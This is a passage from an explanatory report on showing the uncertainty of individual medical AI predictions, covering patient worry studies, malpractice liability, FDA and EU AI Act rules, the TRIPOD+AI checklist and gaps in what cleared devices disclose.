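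Riley and colleagues' earlier example, a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer with an interval of 0.1% to 10%, shows why a single policy will not suit everyone. The model predicts 5 cancers among 1,000 men with this risk, but the data are compatible with anything from 1 to 100. The top of the range might frighten any of these men. A healthy 40-year-old could act on it, but an 85-year-old with several other illnesses might only be left with the worry.

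An interval can also make an unlikely value seem more important than it is. If the man's 95% interval leaves equal shares outside each end, the model gives only a 2.5% chance that his risk is above the upper end of 10%. A doctor could instead tell him how much of the uncertainty distribution lies above the risk at which he would choose a biopsy. Riley and colleagues propose using this share to decide whether to seek more information. For example, if 40% of the distribution is above his threshold, another test may be worthwhile.

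### Whether disclosure changes worry, trust or choices

Paul Han and colleagues measured worry directly in two online experiments, published in 2011, that gave adults aged 40 and over a hypothetical personal risk of colorectal cancer. In the first, with 240 participants, people who saw the risk as a confidence interval worried more about cancer than those who saw a single figure, especially if they were less optimistic by nature or read the interval as text rather than in a graphic. In the second, with 135 participants, the researchers added further explanations and pictures, and the difference between text and graphics disappeared.

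This result supports the concern about anxiety, but worry about cancer is different from fear of an AI error. An interval could make a patient worry more about having cancer and less that the AI's output leaves something out. More worry might also help if it leads the 40-year-old to have a useful test. The participants were responding to a hypothetical risk, and the estimate was not presented as coming from an AI.

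More recent evidence on AI is less direct. Marusich and colleagues found that members of the public made more accurate predictions when they saw an AI's uncertainty, but they were judging other people's records, not choosing their own treatment. The Belgian study recorded patients' concerns but did not test any display of uncertainty. A more direct experiment would randomly assign patients to see an AI prediction with or without its uncertainty. It would separately measure their worry about the disease, their fear of an AI error and their trust in the doctor, and record which treatment they chose.

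### Who is responsible after a warning

An uncertainty display can also become evidence in a lawsuit, because it helps show what the doctor knew. In a malpractice case, a court generally asks whether the doctor took as much care as a competent colleague would have. The table shows how lawyers might use the display if the patient came to harm.

| What the display showed | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overruled the AI |
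|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | The patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor ignored a warning | The doctor could cite the warning as a reason for the decision |
| Low uncertainty | The doctor could argue that it was reasonable to rely on the output | The patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor rejected reliable advice |

Doctors already worry about the legal risk of relying on AI, even without an uncertainty display. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians, about an imaginary AI that recommended drug treatment. All ten feared that physicians would rely on the AI without thinking, which could count as negligence. One imagined a physician who accepts the AI's diagnosis of acid reflux in a patient with chest pain and misses a heart attack.

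Some of the physicians also worried about overruling the AI. One was unsure how a lawyer might use a documented rejection of its advice. Most said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to additional liability. A doctor who did this would gain nothing from the AI when it was right and the doctor was wrong, however low its stated uncertainty.

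A warning could also encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or referrals mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the uncertainty measure flagged 1,000, of which 992 contained no serious error. A doctor who feared having to explain an ignored warning might order a further test for nearly all the flagged cases. Better laws might not change this quickly. Mansi and Riedl cite research in which doctors misjudged their legal risk and policy changes did little to alter their perceptions. Their own interviews covered a small sample and did not include an uncertainty display, so the effect of a warning on doctors' legal worries is an inference.

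Responsibility could also shift from the manufacturer to the doctor. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most American states apply to prescription drugs and many medical devices, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. If courts applied the doctrine to AI, a manufacturer would have an incentive to mark many outputs as uncertain. Each extra warning would cost the company little but would add to the doctor's work and legal risk.

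Opinions differ on how to divide liability. Mansi and Riedl cite an American Medical Association position that doctors should not bear full liability when an autonomous AI makes a diagnosis they would not be comfortable making themselves. Several legal scholars would divide liability among doctors, developers and hospitals. The Belgian patients wanted a physician to remain responsible, but one radiologist said AI was not worth the money if physicians still had to supervise everything and take all the responsibility.

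### What the rules ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued two relevant documents, both containing nonbinding recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft dated 7 January 2025, covers what companies should submit when they seek permission to sell an AI device. The FDA's website still marked it as a draft in July 2026. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final version dated 29 January 2026, explains which tools for clinicians fall outside device regulation.

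The EU AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, is a voluntary 27-item checklist for researchers who publish prediction models.

| Document | Overall performance | Uncertainty for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Results with confidence intervals, including results for subgroups | No general recommendation to display it |
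| FDA guidance on decision support | A summary of validation results | Missing or unexpected patient data, but no numerical measure |
| EU AI Act | Accuracy and the measures used to assess it | Help with interpreting the output, but no numerical measure |
| TRIPOD+AI | Results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | No item asks for it |

None of the four calls for developers to show a numerical uncertainty measure with every prediction. A confidence interval for overall performance is much less informative for a patient. If a device detects 360 of 400 cancers, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 93%. The interval shows how precisely sensitivity was measured, but not which patients' cancers the device is likely to miss.

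### Uncertainty in the American guidance

The FDA draft discusses the uncertainty of individual outputs, mainly as information for the agency's own reviewers. It also recommends that a device's public summary describe the statistical confidence of its predictions "as applicable". A company could follow this recommendation with a general description, without showing a doctor how uncertain the prediction is for a particular patient.

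Companies can also test repeatability, which is how closely repeated measurements of the same patient agree under the same conditions. Suppose three photographs of one skin lesion produce cancer scores of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 16%. The FDA suggests reporting both measures of spread. It also notes that such a study does not compare the results with the true diagnosis, so a device could give consistent results that are wrong.

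Some devices use selective prediction, rejecting poor-quality images before making a diagnosis. This can inflate their measured accuracy, because the rejected images may include difficult cases that they would get wrong. FDA also recommends repeating the analysis on the assumption that the device would have failed on every rejected image. For example, a device that rejects 200 of 1,000 images and classifies 760 of the other 800 correctly has an accuracy of 95%, which falls to 76% if the rejected images count as failures. Its accuracy on all 1,000 images would probably lie between the two, but a hospital that saw only the 95% could not tell how much of that figure was due to rejecting images.

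The FDA also warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. If a company relies on information to make a device safer, the agency recommends checking that users can find, understand and apply it when making clinical decisions. This would be a sensible standard for an uncertainty display, since radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment often misused the AI's probabilities.

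In its decision support guidance, FDA comes closer to asking for information about each patient. To fall outside device regulation, software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA recommends that the output identify relevant "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted data. In one example, software uses a lung patient's daily step count to suggest follow-up options, and shows the clinician how many days of data are missing or whether the counts vary widely. Similarly, the intensive care clinicians interviewed by Harrigan and colleagues wanted to know the source of the uncertainty more than its size.

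This approach does not cover software that analyses medical images or software that gives recommendations directly to patients; both remain devices. FDA also excludes tools for urgent decisions, because clinicians would not have time to review the reasoning and would be more prone to automation bias. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the agency has still not clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

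More specific recommendations on uncertainty may follow. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026), which argues against reporting only the most likely label, lists an FDA webpage on measuring uncertainty in AI devices. The paper classifies the page as regulatory research rather than guidance, so companies do not yet have to follow it.

### European law and the reporting checklist

Three articles of the EU AI Act are most relevant to uncertainty. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and overrule its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions.

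A developer could use an uncertainty display to help meet Articles 13 and 14, but could also try to meet them with good instructions and training. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay of up to a year.

The Act entitles patients to little information about individual predictions. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. These include systems that triage emergency patients, but not medical devices in general. Where the duty applies, organisations must disclose that AI is used, but they do not have to disclose how uncertain its output is.

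The TRIPOD+AI checklist asks researchers to publish enough detail for others to apply the model to new patients. Riley and colleagues go further and ask developers to also publish what is needed to calculate intervals.

### What authorised devices disclose

Public information about authorised devices often omits basic facts about how they were tested. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared from 1995 to 2023.

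| Information reported | Devices | Share of all 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| An assessment of bias | 60 | 8.7% |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 31 | 4.5% |

These figures cover the evidence for each device as a whole, not whether devices display the uncertainty of individual predictions. Many buyers apparently could not calculate even the uncertainty of the overall results, because that requires the sample size. Where a sample size was available, the median was 300. By the rule of three, if a test on 300 independent cases found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

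Few AI devices undergo trials that could show whether a warning helps patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, only 3 of 1,059 cleared radiology devices had registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study.
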